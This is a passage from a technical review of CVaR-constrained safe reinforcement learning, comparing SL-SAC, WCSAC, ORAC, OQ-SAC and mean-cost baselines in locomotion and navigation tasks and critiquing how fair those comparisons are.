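Keswani and colleagues trained SL-SAC on six speed-limit tasks and four navigation tasks, with five seeds and a budget of 25. SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost in seven of the ten tasks, including one tie with WCSAC. In four of the speed-limit tasks, its cost was 19% to 63% lower than the next-best method's. The 19% figure comes from the Hopper task, where the mean was 12.5 with a reported error of 23.4, so it is not reliable evidence of a reduction.

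Once a policy is within budget, a lower cost is not an advantage in itself, so the table compares returns and gives mean costs in brackets. The last column shows the mean-cost method with the highest return among those within the mean budget. TD3 is another off-policy actor-critic algorithm. A PID multiplier responds to the current violation, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

| Task | SL-SAC | WCSAC | Best mean-cost method |
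|---|---|---|---|
| Ant speed | 3,104 (3.6) | 2,846 (10.6) | SAC-PID: 1,823 (4.6) |
| Walker2d speed | 3,004 (5.1) | 2,705 (29.1) | TD3-Lagrangian: 2,873 (23.6) |
| Hopper speed | 1,293 (12.5) | 1,040 (15.4) | SAC-Lagrangian: 935 (18.6) |
| CarCircle1 | 17.7 (8.9) | 17.0 (15.8) | SAC-PID: 28.4 (11.3) |
| CarGoal1 | 22.2 (10.1) | 10.3 (6.8) | SAC-PID: 23.9 (21.5) |
| PointCircle1 | 46.7 (19.2) | 36.4 (10.7) | TD3-Lagrangian: 69.6 (4.0) |
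| PointGoal1 | 11.0 (16.9) | 5.5 (3.2) | TD3-PID: 16.4 (17.4) |

SL-SAC did best in the speed-limit tasks shown here. In all four navigation tasks, a mean-cost method earned more reward than SL-SAC while keeping its mean cost within the same budget, and in PointCircle1 its cost was also much lower. SL-SAC was less conservative than WCSAC, the earlier tail method, and earned more reward than it in every navigation task.

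SL-SAC constrains the tail of the cost, but its main results include only mean costs. Since CVaR at 0.1 is at most ten times the mean here, any set of test episodes with a mean of 2.5 or less met the tail-safe standard. SL-SAC's mean was 0 in HalfCheetah, 0 in Humanoid and 2.4 in Swimmer, so it met the standard in those tasks. In the other seven, the mean doesn't show whether it did. The tests also used deterministic policies, which removes one source of rare bad episodes.

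In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the cost limit was 0.1, and colliding or driving off the road had a cost of 1. SL-SAC had a lower average cost than the baselines, but every method ended above the limit.

### Several agents with a joint tail constraint

Exploration becomes harder still when several agents learn at once, because each one's risks depend on what the others do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends WCSAC to this setting. Its algorithm, WCMASAC, constrains a joint CVaR for the whole group, updates the agents in sequence, and encourages exploration with soft actor-critic's entropy bonus. Liu and colleagues report higher reward and fewer violations than their baselines in tasks based on Safety-Gymnasium. They also prove that the algorithm converges to a generalised Nash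 equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy within the shared constraints. This equilibrium may not be the best joint policy, since the agents might all gain by changing together.

### Separating exploration from the other changes

SL-SAC differs from WCSAC in its reward critics, its optimiser and its multiplier, and no experiment changes the multiplier rule alone. A version with a single pair of reward critics still performed well, so the larger ensemble does not fully explain SL-SAC's performance. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced the average cost with little loss of return, but it changed both the actor's penalty and the multiplier. A tighter budget on the mean cost might have had the same effect.

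Keswani and colleagues tested the effect of the noise by replacing the reward critics' noisy optimiser with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Returns fell and costs varied more. They also tried the noisy optimiser on the cost critic, which became less stable. Cost estimates fluctuated more in HalfCheetah, and the Walker2d agent was not consistently safe late in training. They conclude that noise helps the reward critics explore but makes upper quantiles harder to estimate precisely.

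That may be right, but the two optimisers also differ in how they use the gradient. The noise is very small. For example, with the reported temperature and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise added to each weight per update has a standard deviation of less than 0.000005. Running the same optimiser with the noise set to zero would separate the two effects.

ORAC's ablations vary the degree of optimism and the number of critics in PointButton1. At α = 0.5, only the main experiment's settings, β_R = 4 and β_C = 1, kept CVaR within the budget of 10. The four other settings gave CVaRs between 10.3 and 14.3. McCarthy and colleagues did not test both constants at zero, so we can't tell whether the optimism helped or whether any shift along the gradient would have done as well. The number of cost critics had no consistent effect. Each CVaR below is at the level used for training.

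| Cost critics | WCSAC, CVaR at 0.5 | ORAC, CVaR at 0.5 | WCSAC, CVaR at 0.25 | ORAC, CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 |

ORAC has the lower tail cost in five of the eight comparisons. Most of these figures come from only four seeds, so the differences between rows are probably due to chance as much as to ensemble size. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm with three cost critics, OQ-SAC, is an adaptation of ORAC.

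COX-Q's ablation isolates the effect of exploration best because it keeps the critics the same and compares ORAC's optimistic exploration, COX-Q's, and none. All three versions had higher returns than the other baselines, so the gain in return came mainly from the critics. In the speed-limit tasks, both kinds of exploration raised the cost incurred during data collection, but COX-Q's restrictions kept it within the budget. In the navigation tasks, the three versions performed almost identically. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% in PointPush1, so COX-Q's correction was rarely needed.

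Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in the navigation tasks is that the critics underestimate cost early in training, because costly events are rare. WCSAC had the opposite problem in the maze, where it got stuck because it overestimated the cost of the long route. Optimism about cost can correct an overestimate by leading the agent to try the option and observe its actual cost, but it makes an underestimate worse until the agent has incurred enough costs to learn from. Li and colleagues suggest training more often on informative transitions, which would bias the critic unless corrected.

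## Do tail critics beat mean-cost methods? The 2026 evaluation

Most of the evidence for tail critics comes from the researchers who designed them, and few of their experiments measured cost in the worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured it the same way for every method, running each trained policy for 100 episodes of at most 1,000 steps and taking the policy's average action rather than sampling one. Each navigation episode had a new layout. The budget on undiscounted episode cost is 25, and CVaR at 0.1 is the average of the ten highest episode costs. Most results cover three training seeds. A method counts as safe on a task only if the policy from every seed is tail-safe.

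### Five mean-cost methods in navigation

The 2026 evaluation first tested five mean-cost methods on three navigation tasks. Two of the methods have not yet appeared in this report: TRPO-Lagrangian, a trust-region method with a Lagrange multiplier, and FOCOPS, which avoids CPO's second-order calculations.

| Task | Method | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
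| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

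The tails are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But only CPO is safe on average and unsafe in the tail, with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. In the other eight rows, the mean is over budget too, so these methods didn't satisfy their own constraint. Their results are weak evidence of how safe the tail would be if the mean constraint held.

Short training may be part of the reason. Each run in the 2026 evaluation lasted 1 million steps, and CPO earned a return of 2.9. In Yang and colleagues' 2022 experiments, CPO trained for 4.5 million steps on a similar PointGoal task and earned 21.5.

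The table also suggests how far a designer would have to lower the mean cost to make each policy tail-safe. In PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian's tail cost is 2.4 times its mean, so its mean would have to fall to about 10 if the cost distribution kept its shape. CPO's tail cost is 7.3 times its mean, so under the same assumption its mean would have to fall to about 3.4. A mean-cost method with a lower budget is therefore the natural baseline for any tail method.

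### Four stricter kinds of constraint

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four families of stricter constraint in 38 single-seed training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs) uses a critic that predicts whether a violation lies ahead. Its target is the larger of the current violation, 0 or 1, and the discounted prediction for the next state. One version maximises reward where the critic predicts safety and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere. The critic gives the same value to one violation as to a hundred in a row, so it can't make use of a budget of 25.
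- **Budget as state** (4 runs) is the method described earlier that adds the unspent share of the budget to the state.
- **A tail-driven multiplier** (12 runs) keeps the mean-cost critic of SAC-Lagrangian but adjusts λ using the tail of the last ten episode costs. With only ten episodes, CVaR at 0.1 is the highest single cost, so λ is very noisy. Some runs used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation instead.
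- **A quantile critic** (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of the cost return. The actor's penalty is the average of the upper ones, and λ follows the CVaR of observed episode costs.

The quantile version is close to the design suggested in earlier sections, because it combines a tail estimate for each action with a multiplier that doesn't depend on the critic. It still failed the same way as the others. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR at 0.1 stayed above about 130 in PointGoal1 and often rose. In PointButton1, the quantile critic and the tail-driven multiplier had returns near zero and CVaRs between 200 and 420.

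The tail in PointGoal1 can still be controlled. The hazards there don't move, so a robot that starts outside them and stays still incurs no cost and earns almost no reward. That policy is tail-safe. The tested methods also had returns near zero, but with much higher tail costs. Their robots must have kept entering hazards without making progress towards the goal, which looks like a failure of training.

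Other experiments came closer to a safe tail. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reported a return of 32.8 for ORAC on a modified PointGoal1, with a CVaR at 0.25 equal to the budget of 10, so its CVaR at 0.1 was at most 2.5 times the budget. Keswani and colleagues reported a mean cost of 3.2 for WCSAC on PointGoal1, so its CVaR at 0.1 was at most 32, but its return was only 5.5. The ORAC experiment had shorter episodes and five times as many training steps, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that better results than those of the 2026 runs are possible.

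### How OQ-SAC works

Tetteh and Fleming then tested their adaptation of ORAC, called optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC). Each of its three cost critics predicts 16 quantiles. The actor's penalty is λ times the average of the four highest quantiles, so training uses CVaR at 0.25 although the evaluation uses 0.1.

To collect data, OQ-SAC shifts actions towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost, as ORAC does, but it starts from a sampled action instead of the policy's average action. The shift has a length of 0.03 in units of the action limits. A quarter of each critic batch comes from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest immediate costs. If 1% of all transitions have a cost, this oversampling raises their share of the batch to about 3.3%. Tetteh and Fleming describe no correction for it, so the critics may overestimate cost.

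The largest change from ORAC is that λ stays fixed, at between 20 and 30 in locomotion and at 0.06 or 0.15 in navigation, where rewards are much smaller. Training therefore does not use the budget of 25. The designer chooses λ for each task and checks afterwards whether the policy is safe, which is the manual trade-off that constrained reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid. Tetteh and Fleming fixed λ because an adaptive version was unstable in a single run on the Ant task, where the training return was 2,715 but the final return was −628.

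The low cost in HalfCheetah is unsurprising because the penalty weight λ is so high. It is 25, while OQ-SAC earns a reward of about 2.9 per step. Even if the penalty used only the mean cost, one step above the speed limit would have to earn as much as nearly nine ordinary steps to be worthwhile. In PointGoal1, where OQ-SAC could earn about 0.027 per step, λ is 0.06, equal to only about two steps of reward.

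### OQ-SAC's results

Tetteh and Fleming compared OQ-SAC with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on four locomotion tasks with speed limits and four navigation tasks. They set the CVaR level to 0.1 throughout.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
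| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was safe on every seed in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. In Walker2d, one of its five seeds had a CVaR of 28.3, slightly over the budget. SAC-Lagrangian was safe on every seed in Ant and Walker2d, but it was run on only three seeds in Walker2d, so it had fewer chances to fail there. In Ant, it also earned more reward than OQ-SAC. OQ-SAC's advantage was clearest in HalfCheetah, where both mean-cost methods had tail costs more than 20 times the budget.

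No method was tail-safe in any navigation task. PPO-Lagrangian, a mean-cost method, had a higher return and a lower tail cost than OQ-SAC, a tail method, in PointGoal2, PointButton1 and CarButton1, although some differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

### Removing the tail penalty

Tetteh and Fleming use ablations to test whether OQ-SAC's success in locomotion comes from its tail penalty. One version penalises the mean cost, averaging all 16 quantiles instead of the top four. Another keeps the tail penalty but doesn't shift actions during data collection.

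| Version | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR at 0.1 | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| No action shift | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

Every version was tail-safe on all three seeds. In Hopper, the mean-cost version had the highest return and the lowest tail cost, though returns varied widely between seeds. The HalfCheetah returns are not comparable because the full version trained for half as many steps. The tail penalty was therefore unnecessary for a safe tail in either task, probably because the high fixed weight on cost was enough.

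The ablation is less informative about distributional critics in general, because its mean-cost version still learns quantiles and averages them. In Yang and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a quantile critic improved control of the mean cost without a tail constraint, and it could do the same here. Comparing OQ-SAC with a version whose critic learns only the mean cost would test this.

Tetteh and Fleming also used one seed to train two ordinary mean-cost methods, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, with cost budgets of 25, 10 and 5. They then tested the tail of each policy's cost against the original budget of 25.

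| Task | SAC-Lagrangian, best tail-safe return | PPO-Lagrangian, best tail-safe return | OQ-SAC return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,693 (budget 10) | none | 2,868 |
| Hopper | 1,000 (budget 5) | 1,319 (budget 5) | 877 |

In Hopper, both mean-cost methods produced a tail-safe policy with a higher return than OQ-SAC's average, but in HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC's return was much higher. With only one seed, we can't tell how reliably a lower budget works, but the test shows that a method with no tail estimate can produce a tail-safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming did not report this comparison for navigation, where mean-cost methods had the largest tails.

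### The WCSAC baseline

The 2026 evaluation compared OQ-SAC with a tail method, a Gaussian version of WCSAC with α = 0.1. WCSAC was safe in HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,756, close to OQ-SAC's. It was also safe in Ant, but its return was −683. It was unsafe in Walker2d and Hopper, with average CVaRs of 34 and 180.

However, this version kept λ fixed at 5 in every task, while OQ-SAC's λ was four to six times as high and differed between tasks. The original WCSAC adjusts λ during training, so the comparison tests a Gaussian tail penalty with one fixed weight, not the original algorithm. In Hopper, an adaptive λ might have responded to the high cost if the critic's estimates reflected it. In Ant, an adaptive version could also be unstable, as OQ-SAC was.

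### Safe episodes that also earn reward

To explain the difference between locomotion and navigation, Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time in HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time in Walker2d, and the median return of those safe episodes was above 2,900. In PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. In PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

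Part of this pattern follows from the definition of tail safety. If 10% or more of episodes exceed the budget, every episode in the worst tenth is over budget, so CVaR at 0.1 is too. A tail-safe policy must therefore stay within budget in more than 90% of episodes. If its average return is also high, most of those safe episodes will usually be rewarding. Finding many safe, rewarding episodes after successful training therefore confirms that it worked without explaining why. To predict which tasks are controllable, researchers would need to measure something before they train the tail method, such as how often an ordinary mean-cost policy produces such episodes.

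Tetteh and Fleming looked for a cause by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1. They kept λ at 0.06 and used one seed.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

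The tail cost grows with the number of hazards, as expected, except in the run with two hazards. In that run the robot earned no reward, yet its six unsafe episodes had an average cost of at least 177. This looks like a failed training run, and with one seed per setting we can't tell how much the other rows also depend on luck.

The one-hazard result is the most informative. Safe, rewarding episodes were common, but ten out of 100 exceeded the budget, which is just enough to guarantee that the policy is not tail-safe. A slightly higher λ might have fixed this, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't vary it. Since no setting was tail-safe, the test has no success to compare with the failures, so it neither supports nor refutes their explanation. They acknowledge that task type and cost pattern are confounded, because every success was in locomotion and every task where all methods failed was in navigation.

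### Other comparisons with WCSAC

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) ran an earlier comparison with longer training. They trained WCSAC at α = 0.5 and four mean-cost methods for 10 million steps on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using three seeds, ten test episodes per seed and a budget of 25. The table gives CVaR at 0.5 in brackets after each return.

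| Task | WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 1.3 (139.6) | 57.5 (202.3) | 35.5 (24.5) | 19.8 (140.1) |
| PointGoal1 | −5.1 (73.1) | 25.7 (83.0) | −0.4 (85.2) | −1.6 (49.0) |
| Hopper speed | 458 (75.7) | 1,218 (311.5) | 531 (19.2) | 868 (15.2) |

WCSAC had a lower tail cost than SAC-Lagrangian, but also a lower return. In every task, at least one on-policy mean-cost method had both a higher return and a lower tail cost than WCSAC. CPO even met WCSAC's constraint in PointCircle1, with a return of 35.5. The on-policy methods may train more reliably, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of constraining the tail. It does show that SAC-Lagrangian is too weak to be the only baseline.

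Eckel and colleagues also built a simpler task in which the agent moves around a forbidden circle. At the hardest level, WCSAC had a return of −15.4 and a CVaR (at 0.5) of 0.01. SAC with a smoothed logarithmic barrier on the mean cost had a return of −14.0 and a CVaR of zero. Eckel and colleagues describe WCSAC's policies as safe but very conservative.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compares seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each (175 runs). Its new method trains five mean-cost critics and adds a small penalty for actions on which they disagree. It also tests PPO with a 32-quantile cost critic, and a version of PPO that has no distributional critic but gives more weight to the sampled episodes with the highest cost. Each policy ran for 20 episodes, so the tail measure, CVaR at 0.05, is the highest cost among those episodes. The table gives it in brackets as an average cost per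 step.

| Task | Quantile critic | Weighted episodes | BCPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 10.0 (0.349) | 17.1 (0.053) | 17.4 (0.173) |
| Button1 | 18.6 (0.416) | 14.2 (0.275) | 15.3 (0.254) |
| Push1 | 0.32 (0.282) | 0.19 (0.284) | 0.72 (0.198) |
| Hopper | 533 (0.011) | 607 (0.009) | 773 (0.013) |
| Ant | 797 (0.123) | 910 (0.067) | 1,287 (0.159) |

Weighting the sampled episodes gave a higher return and a lower tail cost than the quantile critic in Goal1, Hopper and Ant. The quantile critic was better on both measures only in Push1, by a very small margin. These results give no sign that quantile critics have an advantage, but they are not strong evidence against them, because there were only five seeds and the results differed widely between seeds.

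The PPO-Lagrangian baseline had much higher tail costs in all five tasks, but its code came from the OmniSafe library, while Hou and colleagues wrote the three methods in the table themselves. In Ant, BCPPO's multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of recorded updates. When the multiplier is zero, BCPPO is ordinary PPO with no cost penalty. Its tail cost was still less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's, and its return was a third, so most of the difference in tail cost must come from something other than the constraint.

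Hou and colleagues found that 18 of the 175 policies met the mean budget but not the tail budget. This confirms that the problem exists outside invented examples, but 20 episodes can easily miss a rare event. If 2% of episodes have a very high cost, there is a 67% chance that none appears in the sample. The cost is also artificial, since it combines the size of the action with a penalty for large readings from the robot's sensors and doesn't represent a physical hazard.

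An older result, from *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), favours the tail constraint. PPO with a CVaR constraint achieved higher reward and lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian in both test environments. But a policy with higher reward and lower mean cost would also be a better solution to the mean-cost problem that PPO-Lagrangian was trained to solve. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from better training, and a mean-cost method might have matched it.

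### State augmentation and reward penalties

Instead of learning the distribution of future cost, an algorithm can record the cost so far and penalise the reward when an episode goes over budget. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state. In the version for tail risk, the agent maximises

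E[R] − λE[max(C − d, 0)]

where R is the discounted reward and C the undiscounted episode cost. They prove that the best policy for a given λ also maximises reward subject to some limit b on the average excess, E[max(C − d, 0)]. They call this a CVaR constraint, but it fixes the threshold at d instead of choosing the threshold that gives CVaR. The two are still closely related. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, an average excess of at most b guarantees

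CVaR_α(C) ≤ d + b/α

To keep CVaR at 0.1 within 25, a designer could therefore set the threshold at 15 and limit the average excess over it to 1, without using a distributional critic. Learning is difficult, though, because the agent receives penalties only after it exceeds the threshold. The method also divides each penalty by γᵗ to cancel the discounting, so if γ is 0.99, a penalty at step 500 is multiplied by about 150.

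Safe SAC also learns two mean-cost critics. It allows only actions for which the cost so far plus the higher of the two estimates of future cost stays within the budget. In StaticEnv, with a budget of 8, it performed about as well as WCSAC. In a highway merging task it had slightly higher reward and lower cost, and in two other tasks it mostly had similar costs and higher reward.

This comparison doesn't settle which approach controls the tail better, because Jiang and colleagues ran WCSAC at α = 0.9, which is almost a mean constraint, and reported average costs. They attribute Safe SAC's higher reward to its two reward critics and entropy bonus, but the original WCSAC has these too. The result does suggest that a method that tracks past cost can match WCSAC on simple tasks without a distributional critic. A similar budget-as-state method that Tetteh and Fleming ran failed in PointGoal1,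 where layouts vary and there are more hazards.

### What a fair comparison has to match

The first requirement is the mean cost each policy achieves, which can differ greatly even when the methods share a budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's PointButton1 results, OQ-SAC has a higher tail than SAC-Lagrangian in absolute terms. Its tail is a smaller multiple of its mean (4.0 compared with 5.4) only because its mean is 99 rather than 45. In PointGoal2, the means are almost the same, at 58 for OQ-SAC and 55 for SAC-Lagrangian, and OQ-SAC has a lower tail (358 compared with 475) and a higher return. But PPO-Lagrangian has a tail of only 297 despite a mean of 90, so even this result doesn't favour tail methods in general.

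A better test would train the mean-cost method with several budgets, for example 25, 15, 10, 5 and 2.5, and plot each policy's return, mean cost and CVaR. The tail method is useful if it has a lower CVaR than mean-cost policies with the same mean cost and return. Changing the budget may affect some methods more than others. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), WCSAC's performance on a pole-balancing task was less sensitive to the budget than that of D-ATACOM, which enforces its constraint more strictly. The comparison should therefore use the costs the policies incur, not the budgets they were trained with.

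Two policies' tail costs are directly comparable only if their returns match, because a robot can be safe by doing nothing. If one policy has a tail cost of 20 and a return of 2, and another has a tail cost of 30 and a return of 20, the researcher should tighten the second policy's cost constraint until the tail costs are equal, then compare returns.

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same tuning effort. OQ-SAC used five values of λ across the eight tasks, while its main baselines used a standard budget. A good mean-cost baseline should also correct known errors in its critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that SAC-Lagrangian severely underestimates cost because its actor favours actions whose cost estimates are too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely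 to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9. Bootstrapping can then pass this error on to earlier states. Wu and colleagues correct for it by training several mean-cost critics and adding a multiple of their standard deviation to their average.

Researchers should choose settings using one set of test episodes and report results from another. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 3% of episodes and no cost in the rest. Its CVaR at 0.1 is 30, so it isn't tail-safe, but it would pass a test of 100 episodes about 42% of the time. If a researcher tried three budgets and each produced such a policy, at least one would pass about 80% of the time. Tetteh and Fleming's single-seed test of lower budgets is open to this error because it reports the best policy that passed.

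Finally, the test should separate the effect of the critic from that of the constraint. This requires four versions of one algorithm, pairing a mean-cost or quantile critic with a mean or tail constraint. A mean-cost critic can't supply a tail penalty for each action, but the algorithm can still update its multiplier using the CVaR of observed episode costs, as in Tetteh and Fleming's tail-driven runs. The four versions should share code, exploration and number of training steps, and each should run with several cost budgets and seeds. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.
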